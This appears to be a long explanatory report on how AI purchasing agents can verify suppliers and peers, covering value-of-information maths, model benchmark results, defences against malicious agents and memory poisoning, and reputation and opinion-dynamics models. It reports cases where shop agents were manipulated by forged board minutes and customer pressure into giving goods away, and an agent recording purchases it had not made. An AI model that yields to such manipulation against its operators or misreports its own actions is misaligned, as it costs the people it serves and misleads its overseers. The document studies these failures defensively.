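| A system the supplier doesn't control | The laboratory issued this certificate; the bank account belongs to this company | Check if the result is worth more than the fee |
| Nobody, until the company has paid | The supplier will ship within two days; the valves it ships will match the ones the laboratory tested | Give the claim no weight, or change the deal so that less depends on it |

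Changing the terms of a deal is often the best way to handle a claim that nobody can check. If the supplier accepts payment on delivery, the company no longer needs to know whether the supplier intends to ship. If the supplier sends ten valves first, the company can test them, although the other 490 might be worse.

The customer-support agents described earlier did well because their rule relied on a claim from the second row, while the models that deferred to invented textbooks relied on one from the third.

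### What a check is worth

The expected value of a check is the loss it prevents, on average, by changing the agent's decision. To calculate it, the agent works out what it would do without the check and what it would do after each possible result, then compares its average earnings with and without the check. It should buy the check if the difference is greater than the fee.

The imperfect laboratory check wrongly fails 10% of honest suppliers and passes 20% of exploitative ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 suppliers are exploitative. Without the check, the agent pays them all, because 10% is below the trust threshold of 20%. With the check, it refuses 8 of the exploitative suppliers, which saves $32,000, but it also refuses 9 honest ones and misses $9,000 in savings. The check is worth $23,000 over 100 suppliers, or $230 per supplier, compared with its cost of $100.

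The same check is worth nothing if only 2% of suppliers are exploitative, because the agent should pay even suppliers that fail it. The calculation should include later orders, however, because a result that doesn't change the agent's decision today might change it next month.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an unreliable check is worthless if the loss from a mistake would be too small or too large. Suppose that 20% of suppliers are exploitative and an honest deal still saves $1,000. If a bad deal would lose less than $500, the agent should pay even the suppliers that fail the check. If it would lose more than $18,000, perhaps because a faulty valve could flood a customer's factory, the agent should refuse even the suppliers that pass. The check's $100 fee narrows the range in which it is useful to losses between about $1,100 and $15,500. Above that range, the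 agent needs a better check, such as testing a sample, or it should buy from the usual supplier.

Repeating a check may add nothing. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) points out that buying a perfect check a second time has no value. Asking the laboratory twice about one certificate is similar, because its records will give the same answer. A different check with independent errors adds information, but often not enough to justify its cost. If 20 of 100 suppliers are exploitative, 76 pass the first check. Running a second, equally accurate check on those 76 would raise the company's earnings by $5,600 but cost $7,600.

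The value of a check also depends on what it tests. According to *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), a wrong action can pass every check meant to confirm it, so the agent should propose specific ways the action could be wrong and test for those. The buyer agent might confirm that the supplier has a website, answers quickly and holds a certificate, but a competent fraudster would pass all three checks. The agent learns more by testing whether the supplier copied the certificate from another company, which it can do by asking the laboratory which company its records list as the holder.

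### How well models choose their checks

Most language models don't do this simple calculation reliably. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help the partner or take over. Each scenario states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could find the exact best choice at each stage by working through every possible sequence of events.

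In one scenario, three jobs need doing, and the model can delegate each one to a partner or pay for a backup. The partner succeeds 90% of the time at types of job it is good at and 30% of the time at others, and there is a 70% chance that it is good at any given type. The backup always succeeds, but using it gives no information about the partner. The first and third jobs are of the same type, but a software update between them may change the partner's ability at that type. The best plan is to delegate the first job and use its result to decide on the third. If the first job succeeds, delegating the third has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the backup's fee of 3.5. If it fails, the expected loss is 5.88, so the backup is better. The second job is of a different type, so its result should not affect the decision about the third.

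In 74 of the scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two partners. A test was worth its fee in 42 of these, and no test was worthwhile in the other 32.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages (324 scenarios) | Tested when no test was worthwhile (32 scenarios) | Skipped a worthwhile test (42 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
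| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 5 skipped the test in only 5 of the 74 scenarios, so it seems to test out of habit, regardless of the test's value. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran many useless tests and also skipped more of the useful ones than any other model did. A general instruction to check more or less would therefore fix one of Haiku 4.5's mistakes but make the other worse.

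The models bought 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 would have had no benefit even if they had been free, and the others had a benefit smaller than their cost. One of the others was the test mentioned earlier, which let an archive team try out a junior source. It cost 0.30 and saved 0.046, so buying it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Gemini then made the best choice at both remaining stages, so a developer who looked only at how the job turned out would probably not notice the wasted fee.

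Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still be too cautious. In another scenario, a partner's work had passed or failed a quality check under a standard contract. The best choice was to keep that contract after a pass and, after a failure, to switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance. Gemini and Sonnet switched to the performance contract after a pass, and after a failure they bought a guarantee that cost more than it was worth.

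An agent can learn as much about a partner from ordinary work as from a test. Chu and Huang identified 15 scenarios in which the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but gave the model useful information about its partner. In one of them, a model could rely on one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku did so in all 15.

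In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet bought the worthwhile audit every time but never chose the more informative way of doing the work, which would have given it similar information. A developer can help by writing the more informative method into the buyer agent's procedures. For example, if the company fits each batch of pumps with valves from one supplier, it can trace a leak to the supplier responsible at no extra cost.

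Giving the models exact probabilities improved few of their decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models how likely each possible state of the partner was, given everything seen so far. Among 396 pairs of usable answers that followed the same history, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse, though most were already right. Qwen3.8 27B went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but only two of its decisions improved among the usable pairs, so most of this gain apparently came from giving fewer unusable answers.

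The code that tracks the buyer agent's suspicion should therefore also calculate the value of each check. The developer would still have to estimate the probabilities, whereas Chu and Huang gave them to their models in the prompt. The models' partners also mostly failed through lack of ability and seldom tried to deceive anyone, and each model played each scenario only once.

An agent can decide whether to question its own user in the same way. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare the expected benefit of a clarifying question with the burden it places on the user. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without tuning. Its advantage was largest, at up to 1.36 points of utility, when questions were a heavy burden. But these questions are meant to find out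 what the user wants, whereas a supplier answering a question may have a reason to lie.

### Checking partners' messages before using them

When several agents work on a problem together, the system can check each message before the others read it. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, built a defence of this kind, called STAR. It has four steps:

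1. A separate model, the verifier, splits each message into sentences and marks each one true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. For each false sentence, it writes a correction.
2. The system adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences to get the sender's suspicion score.
3. If the score is above 0.3, the system inserts the corrections into the message before the other agents see it.
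4. The system excludes suspicious agents from the final vote.

Luo and colleagues tested STAR on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and logic. Three honest agents and two malicious ones discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. In some runs, the malicious agents worked independently. In others, they read each other's messages and either backed up a strong argument or added a new one.

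Teams without a defence answered 36% of questions correctly when the attackers worked independently and 30% when they cooperated, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. With STAR, teams answered 70% correctly in both cases. Most of the improvement came from correcting messages. Against independent attackers, correcting messages without changing the vote raised accuracy to 65%, while removing suspicious agents from the vote without correcting their messages raised it only to 47%. STAR roughly doubled the text the models processed, from about 17,700 tokens (pieces of words) per question to 36,000.

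Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy without an attack, whereas *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false values in an agent's actions, measures task completion with and without an attacker. STAR's reported detection accuracy, which was always above 70%, is the share of malicious agents it catches, so it doesn't count honest agents that are wrongly suspected. Such mistakes could be frequent, because a single sentence that the verifier marks as false with a confidence of 0.4 is enough to exclude an agent. The system could also flag up to three agents in each round, although only two were malicious.

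A verifier of this kind has to know the answer itself, so it can't judge a claim about a supplier's stock. Even when the verifier has relevant knowledge, its comments may not help. Becker and colleagues added a verifier to their debates that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but didn't make the debates more accurate.

Another option is to check where a claim came from instead of how plausible it sounds. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests defences against false claims that an attacker plants in an agent's stored notes. Some of the attacks disguised the claim's origin, for example by passing it through a summary or making it look corroborated by another source. A defence that scored the content of claims let 68% of these disguised attacks through, while one that tied each claim's authority to its original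 source blocked all of them, along with the direct attacks. Across eight models, agents with this second defence carried out exactly the same legitimate actions as agents with no defence.

### Required checks in a real shop

Experiments with a real shop show what can happen when an agent doesn't have to check anything. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic staff.

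The customers talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, the agent announced it would stop offering discount codes, but according to Anthropic, it was offering them again within days.

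In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. The agent's instructions now required it to look up the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. It could also see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required lookups among the changes that made the most difference. But it changed many things at once, including the model, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the effect of the checks alone is unknown.

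Anthropic also added a manager agent that had to approve the shop agent's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots. A copy of the same model is therefore likely to miss what the original missed, which limits its value as a check.

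The required checks covered prices and delivery times, but customers could make other claims. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The agent believed him, though it could have asked a few of the supposed voters.

An agent can also name the right check and then ignore it. Anthropic lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal, whose article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how a reporter posted forged minutes claiming that the board had suspended the manager agent's authority and all for-profit sales. The shop agent told the manager that the minutes appeared to be fabricated. The manager demanded confirmation from one of four named people and told the shop agent to accept no orders without it. After more discussion between the two agents, the manager accepted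 the minutes anyway, and everything in the shop became free. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the partner that built the system, suggested that the shop agent had lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up. A rule in ordinary code that kept prices unchanged until one of the four people confirmed the decision would not have weakened as the conversation grew.

A later agent from Andon Labs resisted a similar trick. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that journalists tested it by asking for odd or illegal goods, and one sent a forged letter on a hotel's headed paper to make a request look official. The agent refused, but it may not have recognised the forgery, because it had also refused requests for firearms and edible insects that came without a letter. With dozens of requests coming in at once, the agent also recorded purchases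 it hadn't made. A buyer agent should therefore check its own notes against bank and delivery records, in addition to checking its suppliers.

### When checks waste money or mislead

Checking everything can cost more than it saves. If the company places 150 orders a year at a tenth of the original size, a $100 check on each is worth at most $80, so checking them all loses at least $3,000 a year, before counting delays. Chu and Huang also cite research showing that intrusive oversight can undermine a collaborator's effort. The agent should check less often as a supplier proves reliable.

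An agent can also spend money checking the wrong partner. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, 107 of the 108 unnecessary tests were of the partner that was certain to stay, rather than the one that might be replaced. The result for the partner that stays would remain relevant for longer, but it still wasn't worth the fee. The most suspicious supplier may also be the wrong one for the buyer agent to check. If the agent has offers from three suppliers whose chances of being exploitative are 2%, 20% and 60%, the laboratory check is worth $560 for the second and nothing for the others, because the agent should pay the first and refuse the third whatever the result.

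A check is most dangerous when the partner controls it. Suppose exploitative suppliers print their own phone number on the certificate and answer as the laboratory, so 90% of them pass instead of 20%. If 20 out of 100 suppliers are exploitative, the agent now pays 72 honest suppliers and 18 exploitative ones. The company saves $72,000, loses $72,000 and spends $10,000 on checks, so it would have done better to refuse all 100. The agent should get the laboratory's contact details from a directory that the supplier can't edit, and treat any document the supplier sends as an unverified claim until an independent source confirms it.

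## Remembering how partners behaved

A buyer agent that keeps a partner record can use a supplier's past deliveries to decide how closely to check the next one. Past deliveries are useful evidence because the supplier can't change them afterward, whereas it can forge a certificate. A language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it can use this evidence only if the developer stores information about past deliveries and adds it to the prompt.

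### How a record changes what an agent checks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen measured how memory affects an agent's willingness to pay for checks. Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent can solve the puzzle for one part. For the other three parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do nothing, spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

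Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when it gave a wrong answer. Between games, the three agents kept a running summary of what had happened. Some models check strangers far more often than others do, so Chen compared each model with a version that carried nothing over between games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 only | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, wrong in game 1 only |
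|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the first four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. These totals include checks on the other agents, which ran the same model and were also usually right. For Opus 4.6, roughly 70% of the reduction came from checking those agents less, so the figures reflect trust in the whole team as well as in D.

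One failure by D in the first game, before it had any record, delayed this trust. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 ended up checking more than they did with a flawless D but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often as it did without memory. Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a flawless D.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D after its failure. Opus 4.6 divided its checks as before, so roughly half of its extra checks fell on teammates that had not failed. Opus 4.6's behavior is partly defensible, because when a volunteer dies, the others learn only that some part of the password was wrong, unless two agents have endorsed different answers to the same puzzle. The pump company would be in a similar position if it had fitted valves from three suppliers at once and its pumps then leaked.

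Chen also varied the timing of two failures. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus 4.6 aimed 53% of its later checks at D, compared with 37% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 57% and 24%. The total number of checks was about the same in both cases. Chen suggests that the agents' summaries present two adjacent failures as evidence of an unreliable partner, while two scattered failures don't form as clear a pattern.

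The averages exaggerate this effect somewhat because they cover all nine games in which D was right, including any before its second failure. If D fails in games 1 and 2, all nine come after the second failure, but if it fails in games 1 and 5, three come before it. If each model had reacted to one failure as in the table, and to two scattered failures as strongly as to two adjacent ones, the average for scattered failures would have been about 43% for Opus 4.6 and 46% for Sonnet 4.6. The measured averages were lower, especially Sonnet's, so spacing still seems to matter, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

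A good opening record had opposite effects on different models. In one schedule, partner D was right for three games and then wrong for two, while in another the two failures came at the start. In the last three games, Opus 4.6 aimed 39% of its checks at D when the failures came later, compared with 55% when they came first. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D more when the failures came later, with GPT-5.1 aiming 92% of its checks at D instead of 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43% instead of 21%.

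GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in all six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust D, kept the fewest in all six. In the five scenarios where D failed at least once, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody volunteered. The ranking of the other models depended on how D behaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D never failed (3.79 coins against 3.80), but fell to 1.92 after two adjacent failures, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

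Constant checking does so badly in the game because agents die when they hesitate. A buyer agent that hesitates too long buys from its usual supplier and pays $1,000 more, so over-checking would hurt the pump company less than it hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### When a longer memory makes agents less cooperative

Memory let most of Chen's agents trust one another more, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that it often had the opposite effect. They had copies of the same model play one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; a trust game; a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot; and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players does best by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

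Most models usually defected when they had no history. Cooperation was usually highest with a history of one to five rounds. With longer histories, it declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed high at every length. The table shows the share of cooperative moves in some of the combinations.

| Game | Model | Sees 2 rounds | Sees 10 rounds | Sees 80 rounds |
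|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Traveler's dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Trust game | Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98% | 90% | 98% |

The decline depended on both the game and the model. Five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, including GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly stopped cooperating in the public goods game. Lower cooperation also reduced the agents' rewards. In the trust game, where full cooperation earns 10 per round, Gemma-3-12B's reward fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80.

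Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to retaliation that continues because the prompt keeps a record of it. Sometimes an agent defects for no good reason and its partner retaliates. If the agents see only the last two rounds, both moves soon drop out of the prompt, so the short memory works as a kind of forgiveness. If they see the last 80, the moves stay in the prompt for 80 rounds, each further retaliation adds another defection, and the model continues the pattern.

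Three experiments support this explanation:

- In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested cooperated substantially more, which suggests that the harm came from the content of the history and not its length.
- They paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. The agent with the longer memory was the less cooperative of the two, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.
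- They counted words in the agents' written reasoning. Words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common as the history grew, but words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. The agents were not becoming more fearful so much as losing sight of what cooperation could earn.

The invented records identify the cause of the problem, but a buyer agent can't use them as a fix because it would forget real frauds. Liu and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not seen in training. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens.

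Another remedy was to have the models answer without writing out their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned about 1.3 per round with reasoning and only 1.00 without it, which is the payoff when nobody contributes.

All these agents played copies of themselves, so the main experiments don't test a long memory against a partner that keeps cheating, which is where it is useful. Suppose the buyer agent sees only the last two orders and pays unless one of them failed. A supplier that always keeps the money will cheat it, wait while the agent refuses two orders, and then cheat it again. The company loses $4,000 on ten of every 30 orders. An agent using the running suspicion calculated earlier would exclude this supplier after its second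 failure.

Chen's results and those of Liu and colleagues are compatible, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in results. Chen's agents shared a goal, had mostly reliable partners, played few games and carried a summary from one game to the next. The agents in *The Memory Curse* could gain by defecting, played for hundreds of rounds and read the raw history. They also ran on open models, some of them small, that lag well behind the best now available.

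### What to store

The developer of the buyer agent can store what happened, a description of it, or a number calculated from it.

| Format | What the model reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every past order and message | An old quarrel fills the prompt and the agent continues it |
| Summary | A few sentences about the supplier | Events become a story, and details that don't fit drop out |
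| Score | One number, such as the probability that the supplier is exploitative | The causes of failures and the sizes of orders are lost |

A score prevents some of the behaviour in these experiments. If a supplier has delivered ten of its twelve orders properly, the agent's suspicion is 16% with the base rate and delivery rates used earlier, so it should check the next order. The suspicion is the same whether the two failures came in successive weeks or six months apart.

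Now suppose a carrier confirms it lost one of the two missing shipments. Without that failure, the suspicion falls to 3%, and the agent can pay without a check. An agent that had stored only the 16% score couldn't tell whether it had already counted that shipment as a failure. The developer should therefore keep a complete log outside the prompt, with the date, size, outcome and known cause of each order, so the score can be recalculated.

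The log also helps when the timing of failures matters. Two failures in one week may share a cause, such as a broken machine, in which case they are weaker evidence of dishonesty than two unrelated failures. They may also mean that the supplier has changed hands, and an agent that can see the dates can ask whether either explanation is right.

The model itself needs to read only the score, the last few orders, and any unresolved dispute. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it. Liu and colleagues leave selective forgetting, summaries and retrieval of relevant records to future work.

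### Reputation among strangers

When a supplier writes for the first time, the partner record is empty, but the agent can ask about the supplier's reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other arrangements that could make self-interested agents cooperate. Six models, told to earn as many points as possible for themselves, played one another in the same four kinds of social dilemma. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

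| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 0.07 |
| Reputation with background | As below, but players also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and players see their partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see the last three rounds | 0.59 |
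| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan they all know | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.80 |

Reputation helped, but much less than direct experience with a partner did. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation with background information can support full cooperation if further rounds are likely enough, so the weak result comes from how the models used the information. They punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But instead of rewarding good records, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

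That last pattern is a problem for any marketplace, because an agent with a good record would gain nothing by keeping it, and one with a bad record would gain a lot by starting again under a new name. But the first round is the only one in which partners have no history, so the pattern could also mean that models became less cooperative as the game went on.

A record of moves is also hard to interpret. If the buyer agent refuses to pay a known fraudster, its own record shows a withheld payment, and an honest supplier that sees only this record may take the buyer for a cheat. Background information is meant to prevent this by showing whom the buyer refused. In the experiment, it lowered the average payoff from 0.32 to 0.23, although the difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle the extra history well. They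 add that a few defectors could spoil a reputation system for everyone, since all other players have to judge each dispute correctly.

Contracts worked best because they make defection less rewarding. With Axelrod's payoffs, suppose the buyer and the supplier agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 3 points to that player. A supplier that takes the money and ships nothing gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by shipping. If the buyer withholds payment and the supplier ships anyway, the supplier gets 3 instead of 0. Each side then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither needs to know the other's past behavior.

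The experiment enforced contracts automatically. A company has to go to court or use a payment service that holds the money, which may cost too much for a small order from abroad. Records and reputation matter most for deals like that.

### Learning whose word to rely on

To use a supplier's reputation, the agent needs to know whether that supplier's past reports were right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such track records. A model answered mathematics or programming questions after seeing answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. It could also see five earlier rounds, enough to work out which peer was reliable.

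To test whether models used those earlier rounds, Zhou and colleagues switched the peers' behavior in the final round, so that the reliable peer answered wrongly and the unreliable one correctly. A model that relied on the peers' past behavior would now do much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of the two small models the researchers had trained changed by at most about five points. These models had been judging the answers themselves and mostly ignoring which peer gave them.

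This made them much less accurate when both peers were wrong. On mathematics questions, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 65% of the time when trained to work alone and 87% of the time with one reliable peer. With two wrong peers, it was right only 49% of the time if they explained their reasoning and 5% if they gave bare answers. It had learned to adopt a peer's answer even when it could have found a better one by itself.

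Zhou and colleagues' remedy divides the work into two steps:

1. The model reads only the history and writes a short profile of how reliable each peer has been. It doesn't see the current question or the answers to it.
2. The model reads the profile, the current question and the peers' answers, and gives its own answer. It no longer sees the raw history.

Because the current answers are hidden in the first step, the model can't judge a peer by how convincing its current answer sounds. Even without training, this raised Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy from 49% to 59% in mathematics and from 65% to 72% in programming when peers explained their reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B also improved, and it reached 100% on both sets of questions after training that rewarded it for naming the reliable peer in the first step. The same reward made Qwen worse when it did everything in one step, because it learned to guess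 the reliable peer from the current answers.

Zhou and colleagues then tested larger models, without training them further, on two sets of harder multiple-choice questions. The four peers were either all honest, with one much stronger than the others, or one was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy for six models, from Qwen 3-30B to Gemini 3 Pro, when the peers explained their reasoning.

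| Questions | Peers | Model alone | Sees peers' answers but no history | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Honest | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| MMLU-Pro | Three deceptive | 82% | 84% | 93% |
| GPQA (science) | Honest | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| GPQA | Three deceptive | 83% | 81% | 88% |

Using the track record helped a great deal against deceivers and caused no loss on average among honest peers, whereas most of the defences described so far lose some cooperation. Individual results are noisier. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85% on GPQA with honest peers, but that is a difference of only three answers on a 40-question test.

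The two steps also create a new weakness. When Zhou and colleagues switched the peers again, models that used the profile did follow the record, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. They warn that a peer could earn trust and then fail or come under an attacker's control. The patient exploiter poses the same risk, so the agent should still check large decisions.

The buyer agent could use one model call to write a profile of a supplier from its log and references, and a second call to read that profile together with the new offer. The supplier's fluent message would then have no influence on how the agent judges the supplier's past behavior.

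### One insistent voice in a group

Suppose five companies' buyer agents share their opinions of suppliers, and one of them keeps insisting that an honest supplier is a fraud. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study how far a single agent can move such a group. They describe the agents' opinions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people change their minds in discussions. After each round, an agent's new belief is

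γs + (1 − γ)αb + (1 − γ)(1 − α)m

Here, s is what the agent believed before the discussion, b is what it believes now, and m is the average of everyone's current beliefs, weighted by how much the agent trusts each of them. The number γ is the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its original belief, and α is how slowly it moves from its current belief towards the group. Both are between 0 and 1.

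Suppose that the four honest agents start with a 10% suspicion of the supplier, and the liar always says 100%. Let γ be 0.2 and α be 0.5, and let every agent give equal weight, 0.2, to all five opinions, including its own. After one round, an honest agent's suspicion is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.172

It is 17% after this round, passes the 20% trust threshold to reach 22% after the next, and eventually settles at 36%. All four companies end up refusing an honest supplier because of one liar. The table shows how the result changes with stubbornness and trust.

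| Stubbornness (γ) | Weight given to the liar | Honest agents' final suspicion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100% | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 36% | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 18% | Pay |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 18% | Pay |

If the honest agents have no stubbornness, meaning no attachment to their original beliefs, they end up agreeing completely with the liar, even though they give it no more weight than anyone else. This happens because the liar is the only agent that never changes its position. Abedini and colleagues prove this result for any connected group with a single immovable agent.

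Stubbornness protects the group, but it also blocks justified warnings. Suppose there is no liar, and one of four agents has just lost money to a supplier. Its suspicion of the supplier is 70%, while the others start at 10%. With γ = 0, the four agree on 25% and all refuse. With γ = 0.5, each agent keeps returning to its initial belief, so the victim settles at 55% and the others at 15%, and those three companies go on paying the supplier. Abedini and colleagues point out that a stubborn agent also gains influence, so an honest but incompetent one can pull the whole group towards its mistakes.

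Reducing the liar's weight avoids this problem, but the group has to know whose weight to cut. In the example, cutting the weight from 0.2 to 0.05 protects the honest agents exactly as well as raising their stubbornness to 0.5, and they can still learn from one another.

The equation describes real models fairly well, even though the agents only exchange messages and don't calculate it. Abedini and colleagues had groups of four, six or eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. Across six models, the fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. When fitted only to the early rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

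The damage depended heavily on the attacker's position. In groups of six, an attacker at the centre of a network, through which all messages passed, turned 65% of initially correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 33% when everyone could talk to everyone and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. A marketplace's rating service is central in the same way. If someone corrupts it, giving it less weight doesn't help an agent with no other source, so the agent needs its own records and at least one other source.

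The defence in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* adjusts each agent's influence as the group works. From time to time, the system's owner gives the agents questions with known answers and assigns more influence to those that get them right. According to the paper's conference abstract, this reduces an attacker's influence "without sacrificing cooperative performance".

The method suits a company that runs all the agents itself. Competing companies have no common owner to set the weights, and an agent that recognises the test questions could answer them correctly and lie about everything else. In trade, however, a buyer agent can eventually check reports against deliveries. If another company's agent vouches for a supplier that then cheats, the buyer agent can give that company's reports less weight.

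### False reputations, new names and lasting blame

Partner records and reputations can be wrong, and some partners will try to make them wrong. The developer should plan for this before the agent starts trading.

**False reputations.** Suppose that 90% of honest suppliers and 30% of exploitative ones can provide a good reference, and that 20% of new suppliers are exploitative. One good reference lowers the agent's suspicion to 7.7%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 2.7%, at which point the agent can pay without a check. But if the supplier's friend controls the accounts behind both references, the second adds no information and the suspicion stays at 7.7%. The agent should then buy the laboratory check, which it would wrongly skip if it treated the references as independent.

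The agent should count separate sources rather than individual references, and include only those it can connect to a real order, for example through a payment service. It should also expect false complaints from a supplier's competitors. If a complaint is unproven, the agent should check the next order rather than refuse it, because a check is a small inconvenience to an honest supplier, while a refusal may end the relationship.

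**New names.** A bad record hurts only a supplier that keeps its name. Suppose that 80 honest suppliers and 20 exploiters approach the company in a year, and that each exploiter uses four names. The company then sees 160 apparent newcomers, and the exploitative share rises from 20% to 50%. Even the imperfect laboratory check is worth buying only when that share is below about 47%, so the agent should refuse every newcomer, including the 80 honest suppliers.

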